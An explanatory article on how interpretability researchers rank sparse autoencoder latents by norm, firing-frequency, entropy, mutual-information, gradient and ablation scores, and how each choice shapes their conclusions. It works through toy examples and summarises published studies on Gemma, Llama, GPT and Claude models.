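# Choosing importance scores for latent features, and how the choice shapes conclusions

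## What does it mean for a latent feature to be important?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a text or an image. Single neurons turned out to be poor units of study because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept represented as a direction across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are widely used to recover these directions. They return thousands or millions of them, so a researcher who wants to understand, edit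 or audit a model has to choose a few to examine. An importance score is any number that researchers use to rank the directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activity from a few parts at a time. Its input is a vector x, the model's activity at one layer on one token (a word or piece of a word). Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps, encoder and decoder, as:

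f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W terms are learned weight matrices, and the b terms are learned offsets. The function σ sets low values to zero. The encoder's output f(x) contains one number for each latent feature, or latent, called its activation on that token. A latent fires when its activation is above zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The decoder multiplies the direction of each latent that fires by that latent's activation, then adds the results. The full set of latents is called the dictionary.

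Suppose the model's activity has only two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents: A with decoder direction (1, 0), B with (0, 1) and C with (0.6, 0.8). On some token, the activity is x = (3.8, 3.4). The encoder projects x onto each direction, which gives 3.8 for A, 3.4 for B and 5.0 for C, and σ sets every value below 4 to zero. Only C fires, with activation 5, and with no offset the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The difference between x and this reconstruction is (0.8, −0.6). Its squared length is 1, compared with 26 for x, so the reconstruction error is about 4%.

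If A and B had fired instead of C, at 3.8 and 3.4, the copy would have been exact but would have used two active latents rather than one. Training has to trade accuracy against the number of active latents on every token. The Gemma Scope loss is the squared error plus a fixed penalty λ for each latent that fires, so the loss is 1 + λ for C alone and 2λ for the exact copy. C alone gives the lower loss whenever λ is above 1. Sparsity refers to how few latents fire per token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that in its SAEs, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token and together explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

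A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a model will perform as well with the reconstructed activity as with the original. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the output of their SAE. The SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance on a common measure that compares the damage with that of setting the layer to zero. However, the patched GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

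### Why ranking is unavoidable

The Gemma Scope dictionaries range from 16,384 latents to about a million, and the main release contains more than 30 million latents. Its successor for the Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the same range of widths. Dictionaries inside companies have been larger, with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, although about 65% of the Claude latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. At a minute per latent, reading the smallest Gemma Scope dictionary would take 273 hours, and reading a million-latent one would take more than eight working years.

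Researchers filter latents before studying them, and their choice of filter already reflects a view of what matters. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a vision model, ranks latents by their average activation on the 50 image patches where each is strongest, then inspects the top 100. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) keeps a latent only if it fires on at least 5% of the validation data and has a non-zero weight in a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations). This leaves 116 of 32,768 latents as candidates for the paper's steering experiments. A latent that fires very strongly on only 1% of inputs could top the aircraft paper's ranking but would be excluded from the SHAP paper's steering experiments.

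### Three questions behind one word

"Important" can mean that a latent accounts for much of the model's internal activity. This sense is closest to what an SAE learns to do. In the example above, C is important by any such standard because it supplies about 96% of the squared length of x.

Importance can also mean that the latent's activation is closely associated with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or naming a language. Researchers measure this with an association score, computed from how activations vary across inputs without changing the model. Correlations, probe weights and differences in average activation between two groups of prompts are all association scores.

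Importance can also mean that the model's output changes when someone changes the latent. This can differ greatly from the latent's share of activity. Suppose the rest of the toy model computes a single logit (the raw score for a possible next token) as 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second. For x = (3.8, 3.4), the logit is 1.0. Removing C's contribution leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the logit is still 1.0. C supplied 96% of the activity but had no effect on the output, which depended entirely on the 4% that the SAE failed to rebuild.

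Real models show milder versions of this. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used an association score to select and rank 39 latents for this kind of task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, even though the edit was four times larger than the corresponding edit to the 23rd-ranked latent. Setting the 23rd to zero raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, using a rule that required roughly this kind of contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. They also prove that, in general, no association score can determine the effect of an edit.

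This distinction dates from the earliest work on the method. Bricken and colleagues asked separately when a latent is active and what it does downstream, and Templeton and colleagues tested "specificity" apart from "influence on behavior". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents one score for how well they reflect the input and another for how well they promote particular output tokens. In random samples from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few latents scored high on both. Still, authors often write "important" without saying which sense they mean. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explicitly define importance as the rise in the model's prediction error when a latent is set to zero.

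### Five families of score

Most published rankings use a score from one of the families below, or a close relative.

| Family | What the number records | Question it addresses | Data needed | Model passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Size of the latent's contribution: activation times the length of its decoder direction | Share of internal activity | Unlabelled inputs | One forward pass per prompt covers all latents |
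| Frequency | Fraction of tokens on which the latent fires | Share of internal activity | Unlabelled inputs | One forward pass per prompt covers all latents |
| Entropy | How evenly the activation spreads over inputs or classes | Association with a behaviour, if the classes are behaviours | Inputs, with labels if the spread is over classes | One forward pass per prompt covers all latents |
| Gradient | Estimated change in the output for a stated change to the latent | Effect on the output | Prompts and a chosen output measure | One forward and one backward pass per prompt cover all latents |
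| Ablation | Actual change in the output after the latent's removal | Effect on the output | Prompts and a chosen output measure | One unedited pass per prompt, plus one more for each latent tested |

The choice of data can change what a score measures. A feature's average activation over arbitrary text measures its share of activity, but the difference between its average activation on refusals and on other replies measures its association with refusal.

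Researchers choose importance scores largely by how much compute they require. With 100 prompts and 16,384 latents, a gradient score takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while exhaustive ablation takes over 1.6 million forward passes. Skipping latents that do not activate on a prompt considerably reduces the number of passes, but usually not enough to make ablation practical as the first filter on a large dictionary.

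Gradient and ablation scores also depend on which output the researcher measures. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) ranks latents by their estimated effect on a narrow task readout, such as the gap between the logits of two names. It then sets candidate latents to zero and uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's full next-token distribution changes. Ranking by the task readout alone would not separate specialists, which have a large effect on the readout but a small KL divergence, from latents that also affect much of the model's other output.

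### Removing a latent and adding one

Ablation removes a latent's contribution and lets the rest of the model run on what remains. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes zero-ablation as subtracting the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the model's activity at the chosen layer. Mean-ablation instead sets the activation to its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an arbitrary part of a network. That argument is weaker for a latent, since its activation is zero whenever it does not fire. With either method, careful studies leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Otherwise the measured change would mix the latent's effect with the damage from replacing the model's activity with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

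Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activity, usually while the model is generating text. This edit is the same on every prompt, whereas an ablation edit scales with the latent's activation and is zero when the latent does not fire. In the toy model, A does not fire on x, so ablating A leaves the logit at 1.0, but adding 2 × (1, 0) raises it to 2.6. Ranking latents by ablation on that token would therefore put A at the bottom, even though steering with A raises the logit.

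Removing a latent and adding one would test different things even if both edits were the same size. Heimersheim and Nanda make this argument for patching, in which researchers copy activations from one prompt into a run on another, and it also applies to latents. If a completion requires two signals, removing either one destroys it, but adding just one to a prompt that lacks both has no effect. If either signal is enough by itself, removing one leaves the completion intact, while adding one produces it. Removal therefore tests whether a latent is necessary and addition tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. Some models also have backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual one, which makes the disabled component look less important than it was.

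Addition introduces a different distortion because the amount added can be very large. Arad and colleagues compute their output score by raising a latent by ten times the largest activation on the prompt. Ablation never moves the model that far from its ordinary activity.

### When a latent is not a concept

All these scores rate individual latents, and a latent need not correspond to one concept. Feature splitting occurs when one concept is spread over several latents, typically as the dictionary grows. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has no single latent for "starts with L". One latent fires on words with a lower-case "l" and another on words with a capital. Each fires less often than a combined latent would, and ablating one leaves the other intact, so both can score low on firing frequency and ablation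 effect even when the model relies heavily on the concept.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one, so the general latent fails to fire on some inputs that match its apparent meaning. In another Gemma-2-2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most words beginning with "S" but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains a small component of "starts with S". Because this latent fires about five times as strongly as the general one normally would, it adds a similar amount of that information. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. The effect vanished when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component before ablating.

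The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with "S", so one latent that carries both facts incurs a smaller penalty than two that fire together. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known features, one of them present 25% of the time and another 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the rarer one could occur only alongside the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. That latent would then fire 20% of the time, even though its feature was still present 25% of the time.

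Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. A general latent can therefore rank lower merely because the dictionary is larger. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a Matryoshka loss, which trains several nested widths at once and helps to reduce absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the smaller widths in such SAEs as tending to hold coarse, widely reused latents, and the larger widths more specific ones. A ranking by firing frequency will thus tend to place the coarse latents higher.

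## What do norm and firing-frequency scores measure?

Norm scores measure how strongly a latent contributes to the reconstructed activations, and frequency scores measure how often it contributes. Neither score uses the model's output.

### Measuring the size of a contribution

Write z_i(t) for the activation of latent i on token t, and d_i for its decoder direction. The size of the latent's contribution on that token is

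contribution = z_i(t) × ‖d_i‖

where ‖d_i‖, the decoder norm, is the length of the decoder direction. A norm score can use the decoder norm alone, the mean or maximum activation alone, or the product.

Mean activation has two versions that are easy to confuse. One averages over every token, including the many where the latent does not fire. The other, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use, averages only over tokens where it does:

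μ_i = (sum of z_i(t) over all tokens) / (number of tokens with z_i(t) > 0)

The all-token mean equals μ_i times the firing frequency. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 50 therefore has the same all-token mean, 0.5, as one that fires on half of all tokens at strength 1. But if both have decoder norm 1, the average squared contribution is 25 for the first latent and 0.5 for the second. SAE training minimizes squared error, so the average squared contribution reflects a latent's importance for reconstruction better than the average activation does.

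Maximum activation depends on a single token, and it can only rise as the sample grows, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Averaging the largest few activations is a compromise. The aircraft study averaged each latent's activations over its 50 strongest image patches.

### Decoder norm needs a fixed scale

A latent with activation 2 and decoder norm 3 contributes a vector of length 6. So does a latent with activation 6 and decoder norm 1, and if their directions match, the two vectors are identical. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form, which holds for any positive number c:

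z_i d_i = (z_i / c)(c d_i)

In an SAE whose σ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, dividing a latent's encoder weights and offset by a positive constant c and multiplying its decoder direction by c leaves the reconstruction unchanged on every input. Choosing c separately for each latent can therefore produce any ranking by decoder norm. Rankings by activation alone can be changed in the same way, but the product of activation and decoder norm doesn't depend on c.

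The ambiguity also causes a problem in training. Many SAEs penalize the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents. As *Aligned Training* (2026) points out, an SAE could then make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder norm at 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped that constraint and instead penalized the product of activation and decoder norm. Rescaling a latent changes neither this penalty nor the reconstruction, so the loss does not determine the individual decoder norms.

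After training, Anthropic multiplied each latent's encoder weights and offset by its decoder norm, and divided its decoder direction by the same number. This leaves the SAE's predictions unchanged and makes every decoder norm 1, so a latent's activation equals the length of its contribution. Decoder norm in an ordinary SAE is therefore either partly arbitrary or the same for every latent. Crosscoders are different because each latent has one activation and two decoder directions, and rescaling leaves the ratio of the two norms unchanged.

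Setting every decoder norm to 1 does not make activations comparable between dictionaries, because researchers often also rescale the model's activity before training. Anthropic multiplied the activity vectors by a constant that made their average length the square root of their number of dimensions. An activation of 5 can therefore mean a large change to one model and a small change to another. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers report how steering strengths translate into the model's own units.

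### When a large contribution changes little

Fixing the scale makes the norm score a sound measure of size, but the later parts of a model respond to some directions much more than to others. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines a small set of directions in Gemma-2-2B that account for much of the norm of the model's activations but have little direct effect on its logits. In the final layer's SAE, only 0.4% of latents aligned substantially with these directions, and three quarters of those latents fired on more than 10% of tokens.

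Some of these latents still affected the output indirectly. Before computing logits, Gemma divides its activity by a measure of that activity's overall size. A large component in a direction that barely affects the logits increases this divisor, which shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed the component along one pair of latents, the model became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed. Other latents aligned with the same directions had almost no effect.

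Size is still relevant, though. In preliminary experiments on a four-layer model, Anthropic set latents to zero or doubled them, and compared the damage with that from other perturbations of the same size. The model was more sensitive to changes in the latents than chance would predict. This supports using SAE directions in general, but also confirms that changes of equal size can have unequal effects.

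*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between latents that matter for reconstruction and latents that help with a task in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Amplifying all of an image's active latents raised one CLIP version's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set from 61.1% to 64.5%. Weighting latents by how they differed between similar images of the same class and of other classes raised it to 82.0%. However, a method that used the same class labels to steer CLIP without an SAE reached 81.9%, so most of the gain probably came from the labels, and the experiment is weak evidence about which latents matter.

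Large contributions can also cancel. Suppose one latent adds (3, 4) and another adds (3, −4). Each contribution has length 5, but their sum, (6, 0), has length only 6. A norm score includes both latents' movement along the second coordinate, even though those movements sum to zero. Removing the first latent leaves (3, −4), which pushes the model in a direction absent from the full reconstruction.

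Delisle and Tan found signs of this in models where a single direction accounts for most of the variance in activity. Their SAEs rebuilt that direction from several dozen latents at once, and the other components of those latents could cancel. For the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects, they removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. Broken cancellation would produce this result, but so would useful information that the latents carry outside the dominant direction.

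### How often a latent fires

The formula for firing frequency is

ω_i = (number of tokens with z_i(t) > 0) / (number of tokens)

Rescaling a latent does not affect this number, because z_i/c is positive whenever z_i is. The drawback is that an activation of 0.01 counts as much as an activation of 100.

The firing frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average number of latents that fire per token. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and let at most 64 fire on each token, so the average frequency could not exceed 0.39%. In a dictionary of a million latents with the same limit, the average could not exceed about 0.006%. A fixed cutoff on frequency is therefore much stricter in a wide dictionary than in a narrow one.

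A dead latent never fires, or almost never fires, in some large sample, so which latents count as dead depends on the sample. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on 10 million samples, and fewer than 1% of its latents were dead by that definition. A latent that fires once per million tokens would not count as dead under Anthropic's definition, but it would probably not fire at all in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

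Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used a stricter rule and counted a latent as firing only if it was active on more than one token in 10,000. By that rule, 58% of the latents in a public dictionary for Pythia-410m were dead, compared with under 3% in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary. They marked the 2% of latents with the highest gradient scores in each dictionary. These made up 4.8% of the firing latents in Pythia but only 2.1% in Gemma. They explain that this gap reflects the number of dead latents in the Pythia dictionary and is not evidence that the models differ.

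Dense latents are at the other extreme. Sun and colleagues define them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, so they fill the top of any frequency ranking. Gao and colleagues inspected several dictionaries for GPT-2 small and found that the two densest latents in each tracked position in the text. One fired on about 40% of tokens, and more as the text went on, while the other fired on about 35%, and more near the beginning. In Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues also found dense latents that track the current topic, and others that promote next tokens with a particular first letter. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

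It is not clear whether dense latents reflect the model or the SAE's training. Gao and colleagues often found pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions among the ten densest latents. They suspected that optimization had failed, with one latent canceling the other's unwanted activations. Sun and colleagues found similar pairs in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, but interpreted each pair as the two ends of a single line, which requires two latents because a latent's activation cannot be negative. To test whether density comes from the model, they removed the dense latents' directions from Gemma's activity and trained a new SAE on the remainder. It had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or one trained after removing an equal number of non-dense directions. Much of the density therefore comes from the model's activity, though this does not rule out some cancellation within pairs.

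### Comparing two sets of prompts

A latent that tracks position will rank high by frequency on almost any text, which is little help to someone looking for latents related to, say, toxic language. Contrast scores address this by comparing two sets of text, one with the behaviour and one without:

difference in mean activation = (mean of z_i on the first set) − (mean of z_i on the second set)

difference in firing frequency = (ω_i on the first set) − (ω_i on the second set)

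A large positive score indicates a latent associated with the behaviour, and a large negative score one associated with its absence. The mean here is the all-token version, so it combines frequency and strength. The two scores can produce opposite rankings, as with these three hypothetical latents:

| Latent | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference in mean activation | Difference in firing frequency |
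|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Fires on 2% of tokens, at strength 40 | Fires on 1%, at strength 40 | 0.4 | 1 percentage point |
| Q | Fires on 60%, at strength 1 | Fires on 30%, at strength 1 | 0.3 | 30 percentage points |
| R | Fires on 50%, at strength 4 | Fires on 50%, at strength 2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The difference in means ranks the latents R, P, Q, and the difference in frequency ranks them Q, P, R. R's difference in frequency is zero because R changes only in how strongly it fires. The difference in means also depends on each latent's scale, so comparing latents this way requires equal decoder norms or a correction for unequal ones.

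*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared three ways of selecting latents in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Two used one of these scores each, and the third kept only latents that stand out on both. The third method would reject R. It guards against selecting latents that stand out for only one reason, but it also discards any latent linked to the behaviour only through its strength. With each score, the top-ranked latents were often not the best set for steering.

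Contrast scores measure association, so they also reflect any other difference between the two sets. If the texts with the behaviour are longer, the GPT-2 latent that fires more as a text goes on will score high on both measures, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour.

### Do frequent latents affect the output more?

If firing meant affecting the output, a wider dictionary with more firing latents would have proportionally more latents that affect the model's predictions. Sarkar and Deka tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with seven Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, chosen so that about the same number of latents fired per token in each. They scored each latent by the average absolute value of its activation times the gradient of an output measure based on KL divergence, and counted it as "causal" if its score exceeded a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that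 2% of the smallest dictionary's latents qualified, and used the same cutoff for all seven.

When the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of firing latents rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of "causal" latents rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. By these definitions, most of the additional firing latents have little estimated effect on the output.

The exact ratios depend heavily on the definitions. The count of firing latents leaves out those that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, and more latents fall below that threshold as the dictionary widens. The "causal" count is also sensitive to its cutoff. At a tenth of the original cutoff, it rose by a factor of 21.4, faster than the count of firing latents. At cutoffs from the original value to ten times higher, it rose by a factor of between 3.1 and 4.4. Sarkar and Deka report that the result failed the robustness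 criterion they had set in advance. In a second sweep, described in an appendix, the ratio stays between 4.0 and 4.7 even at a quarter of the original cutoff. This is hard to reconcile with the first sweep, where the ratio is 12.3 at 0.3 times the original cutoff.

The "causal" count also depends on sparsity. In another set of Gemma Scope dictionaries, where more latents fired per token at larger widths, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. Even with sparsity matched, it first fell to 171 at 65,536 latents before recovering. Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip to feature splitting, in which two latents share one influential direction and can both fall below the cutoff. If they are right, splitting could also lower the count at other widths, and the added latents might matter more as a group than their individual scores suggest.

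Sarkar and Deka also correlated firing frequency with "causal" status in 20 SAEs of four types. They do not name the model for this analysis, but their other comparison of the same four types used Pythia-70m. The types differ in how they keep activations sparse. A standard ReLU SAE penalizes the sum of the activations. A gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. A p-anneal SAE gradually changes its penalty during training to bring it closer to a count of active latents. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token.

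In the gated, p-anneal and ReLU SAEs, the rank correlations ran from −0.70 to −0.10, so latents that fired rarely were more often "causal", though the relationship at −0.10 is very weak. In the TopK SAEs, the correlation was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this exception to the TopK rule, under which a latent fires only if its activation is among the largest on that token. This ties how often a latent fires to how strongly it activates, and because the gradient score multiplies by the activation, the score rises with firing frequency too. The explanation is plausible, but they did not run an experiment to isolate this effect.

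The negative correlations are arguably more surprising. The gradient score is an average over all inputs and is zero wherever a latent does not fire, so, all else equal, latents that fire more often should score higher. For rare latents to score higher instead, their estimated effect when they fire must be large enough to make up for their rarity.

In both analyses, a "causal" latent is one with a high gradient score. Sarkar and Deka did not confirm that each latent was causal by removing it. When they compared gradient scores with measured zero-ablation effects on Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation was only 0.36, so a ranking by ablation could relate to firing frequency quite differently.

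## What do entropy and mutual-information scores measure?

Entropy measures how evenly a latent's firing is spread across categories, such as languages. It works for any number of categories, whereas a difference in means or in firing frequency compares two sets of text. Mutual information measures how much knowing a latent's activation reduces uncertainty about a behaviour.

### Entropy as a measure of selectivity

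Let r_k be the fraction of tokens in category k on which a latent fires. Dividing each of the K rates by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and the entropy H depends only on those shares:

p_k = r_k / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K)

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A latent that fires in only one category has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often in all K categories has the maximum entropy, ln K.

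Suppose a latent fires on 38.8% of French tokens and on 0.4% of tokens in each of German, Hindi and Thai. The rates add up to 40%, so the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. French contributes 0.03 nats and each of the others 0.046, for an entropy of about 0.17. Four equal shares would give 1.39. Swapping the French and Thai rates would leave the entropy at 0.17, so researchers have to look at the shares to learn which language the latent favours.

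Dividing every rate by a thousand also leaves the score at 0.17, although the latent now fires on only about four French tokens in 10,000. A latent that fires only once in the whole sample has an entropy of 0, the best possible score, because all its firing is in one language. Ranking by lowest entropy alone can therefore put latents that have hardly fired at the top, even though there is almost no evidence that they are selective.

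### Thresholds against rare latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapts language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which other researchers had designed for individual neurons. The original method disregards firing rates below the 95th percentile of all rates. In Llama-2-70B, that percentile was 0.505, so a neuron had to fire on about half the tokens of at least one language. In the SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used, it was 0.0007, or 28 tokens in a sample of 40,000.

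They replaced this cutoff by requiring a latent to fire, in at least one language, on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples. This standard is demanding because their SAEs for Llama-3.2-1B let at most 32 of 131,072 latents fire on each token. The average firing frequency therefore could not exceed 0.024%, about a four-hundredth of the 10% threshold.

The requirements remove rare latents, but they also remove latents that specialize within a language. A latent for French legal terms might never fire outside French but would still fail both requirements. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English lost latents this way. English made up 74% of the SAEs' training data, so the SAEs may have divided English among more specialized latents. All five languages in that data had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten languages in the study.

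The loss affected language identification in Gemma-2-9B, where English had the fewest language-specific latents of any language. When the researchers classified texts by how often each language's latents fired, they recognized essentially none of the English texts.

### Language-specific latents in Llama-3.2-1B

The main experiment covered about two million latents across the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Andrylie and colleagues measured each latent's firing rate in 15 languages, computed its entropy and applied the two thresholds. They then counted a latent as specific to every language in which its firing rate was at least half its highest, and kept the latents specific to only one language. This left 540 latents, mostly in the middle and late layers. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern.

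Entropy matters less in SAE-LAPE than the name suggests, because the procedure has no entropy cutoff and the half-of-maximum rule determines the final selection. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens in one language and just under 10% in each of the other 14 would pass this rule, even though its entropy is 2.69 nats, close to the maximum of 2.71. A latent that fires equally often in two languages and nowhere else would fail, despite an entropy of only 0.69. Most of the 540 selected latents had low entropy, but one that fires on formal English writing had an entropy of 1.90.

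The researchers tested whether these latents were interpretable by having GPT-4.1 write an explanation of each one from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly. A language model then used the explanation to predict which of 100 other examples activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Median accuracy was 75% for whole sentences and 76% for highlighted words.

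Andrylie and colleagues report a moderate negative correlation between entropy and explanation accuracy, so more selective latents tended to have more accurate explanations. They measured this only on latents that had passed the filters, so the correlation may not hold for the rest of the dictionary. The test may also be easier for selective latents, because if a latent fires almost entirely on German, an explanation that just mentions German will often lead to the right answer.

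Low entropy did not guarantee a good explanation. One Korean latent in layer 10 had an entropy of just 0.155 and fired on 27% of Korean tokens. GPT-4.1 described it as marking terms related to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but predictions from that description were only 51–52% accurate. The four examples in the top tenth of the latent's activation range were in Korean, Vietnamese, German and English. A few strong activations like these determined the explanation. Entropy counts every firing equally, so the latent's many weak activations on Korean text kept its score low.

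### Rewarding high entropy

Raw entropies are not comparable when the number of categories, K, differs. For a vision SAE, the categories might be 1,000 image labels, in which case the entropy can reach 6.9 nats. Dividing by ln K puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, use this normalized entropy in their ReasonScore, but they reward high values. Their categories are ten words they associate with reasoning because the words mark uncertainty, reflection or exploration. A latent that is active around only one of these words may just track that word, while one that is active around all ten is more likely to track something they have in common. High entropy is desirable when the categories are different signs of the same thing, and low entropy when they are alternatives, such as languages.

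The score for latent i is

ReasonScore_i = a_i × H_i^0.7 − b_i

Here a_i is the latent's mean activation near the reasoning words (from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it), divided by the sum of all latents' mean activations there. The term b_i is the same ratio for the rest of the text. H_i is the normalized entropy of the latent's mean activations around the ten words, so unlike LAPE, it depends on how strongly the latent fires.

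If a latent is active around only one of the words, H_i is 0 and the score cannot be positive. A latent equally active around two of the words keeps 43% of a_i, and one equally active around five keeps 78%. The exponent of 0.7 softens the penalty. Galichin and colleagues call this value a reasonable default that needs further testing.

They applied the score to layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and kept the top 200 of 65,536 latents. They judged by hand that 46 of these fit uncertainty, exploration or reflection. A latent that tracks a writing style common to all ten words would also score well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether latents selected by such contrasts track reasoning or only surface cues.

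### Mutual information

For a latent's activation Z and a behaviour Y, mutual information is

I(Z; Y) = sum over all z and y of p(z, y) × ln[ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

The ratio in brackets compares how often an activation value and a behaviour occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Mutual information is 0 when the activation carries no information about the behaviour. For two equally common behaviours, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, reached when the activation identifies the behaviour every time.

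*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information to choose latents for a steering method called SpARE. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions with passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. For each question, they recorded every latent's activation on the last token of the prompt and whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. They then ranked the latents in each layer by mutual information and kept enough of the top ones to make up a set share of the layer's total. The share was 6% for Llama-2-7B, 7% for Llama-3-8B and 1% for Gemma-2-9B.

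Mutual information can detect relationships that a difference in means misses. Suppose a latent's activation is always 3 when the model answers from the passage, and either 1 or 5, with equal probability, when it answers from memory. The mean is 3 in both cases, and the latent fires every time, so the differences in mean activation and firing frequency are both zero. Yet the activation determines the type of answer, and if both types are equally common, the mutual information is 0.69 nats.

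However, SpARE would make little use of this latent. After selecting latents by mutual information, Zhao and colleagues use the sign of the difference in means to decide whether each one promotes answers from the passage or from memory. Their formulas exclude a latent if the difference is exactly zero. In a real sample it rarely would be, so the direction assigned to this latent would depend on chance.

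Mutual information has two other advantages. It does not change when a latent is rescaled, so latents with different decoder norms remain comparable. It also gives little weight to rare latents. Suppose half of all answers come from the passage, and a latent fires only before such answers. Its mutual information is about 0.0007 nats if it fires on one prompt in a thousand, and 0.22 nats if it fires on one in four. Entropy across the two types of answer would be 0 in both cases.

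The main difficulty is estimation, because a small sample can produce high scores by chance. If 131,072 latents each fired at random on half the prompts, about 512 of them would match the model's answers perfectly on a sample of eight. Real latents fire much less often, so the number would differ, but the risk remains. Zhao and colleagues found that steering improved as they increased the sample used for estimation from 8 to 128 examples, with only slight gains after that. Mutual information is more general than the difference in means, but even with enough data it is not always better for steering. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, neither measure was better on every task.

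### Selective firing and selective effects

Neither score measures how changing a latent affects the model's output. Suppose latents D and E always fire together on Korean text, at the same strength, but later layers respond only to D's direction. The two latents have the same entropy across languages and the same mutual information with any behaviour, but only ablating D changes the model's predictions.

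SpARE's score uses the model's own answer, but it measures only whether a latent's activation and that answer vary together. An earlier part of the model could cause both, in which case changing the latent would not change the answer.

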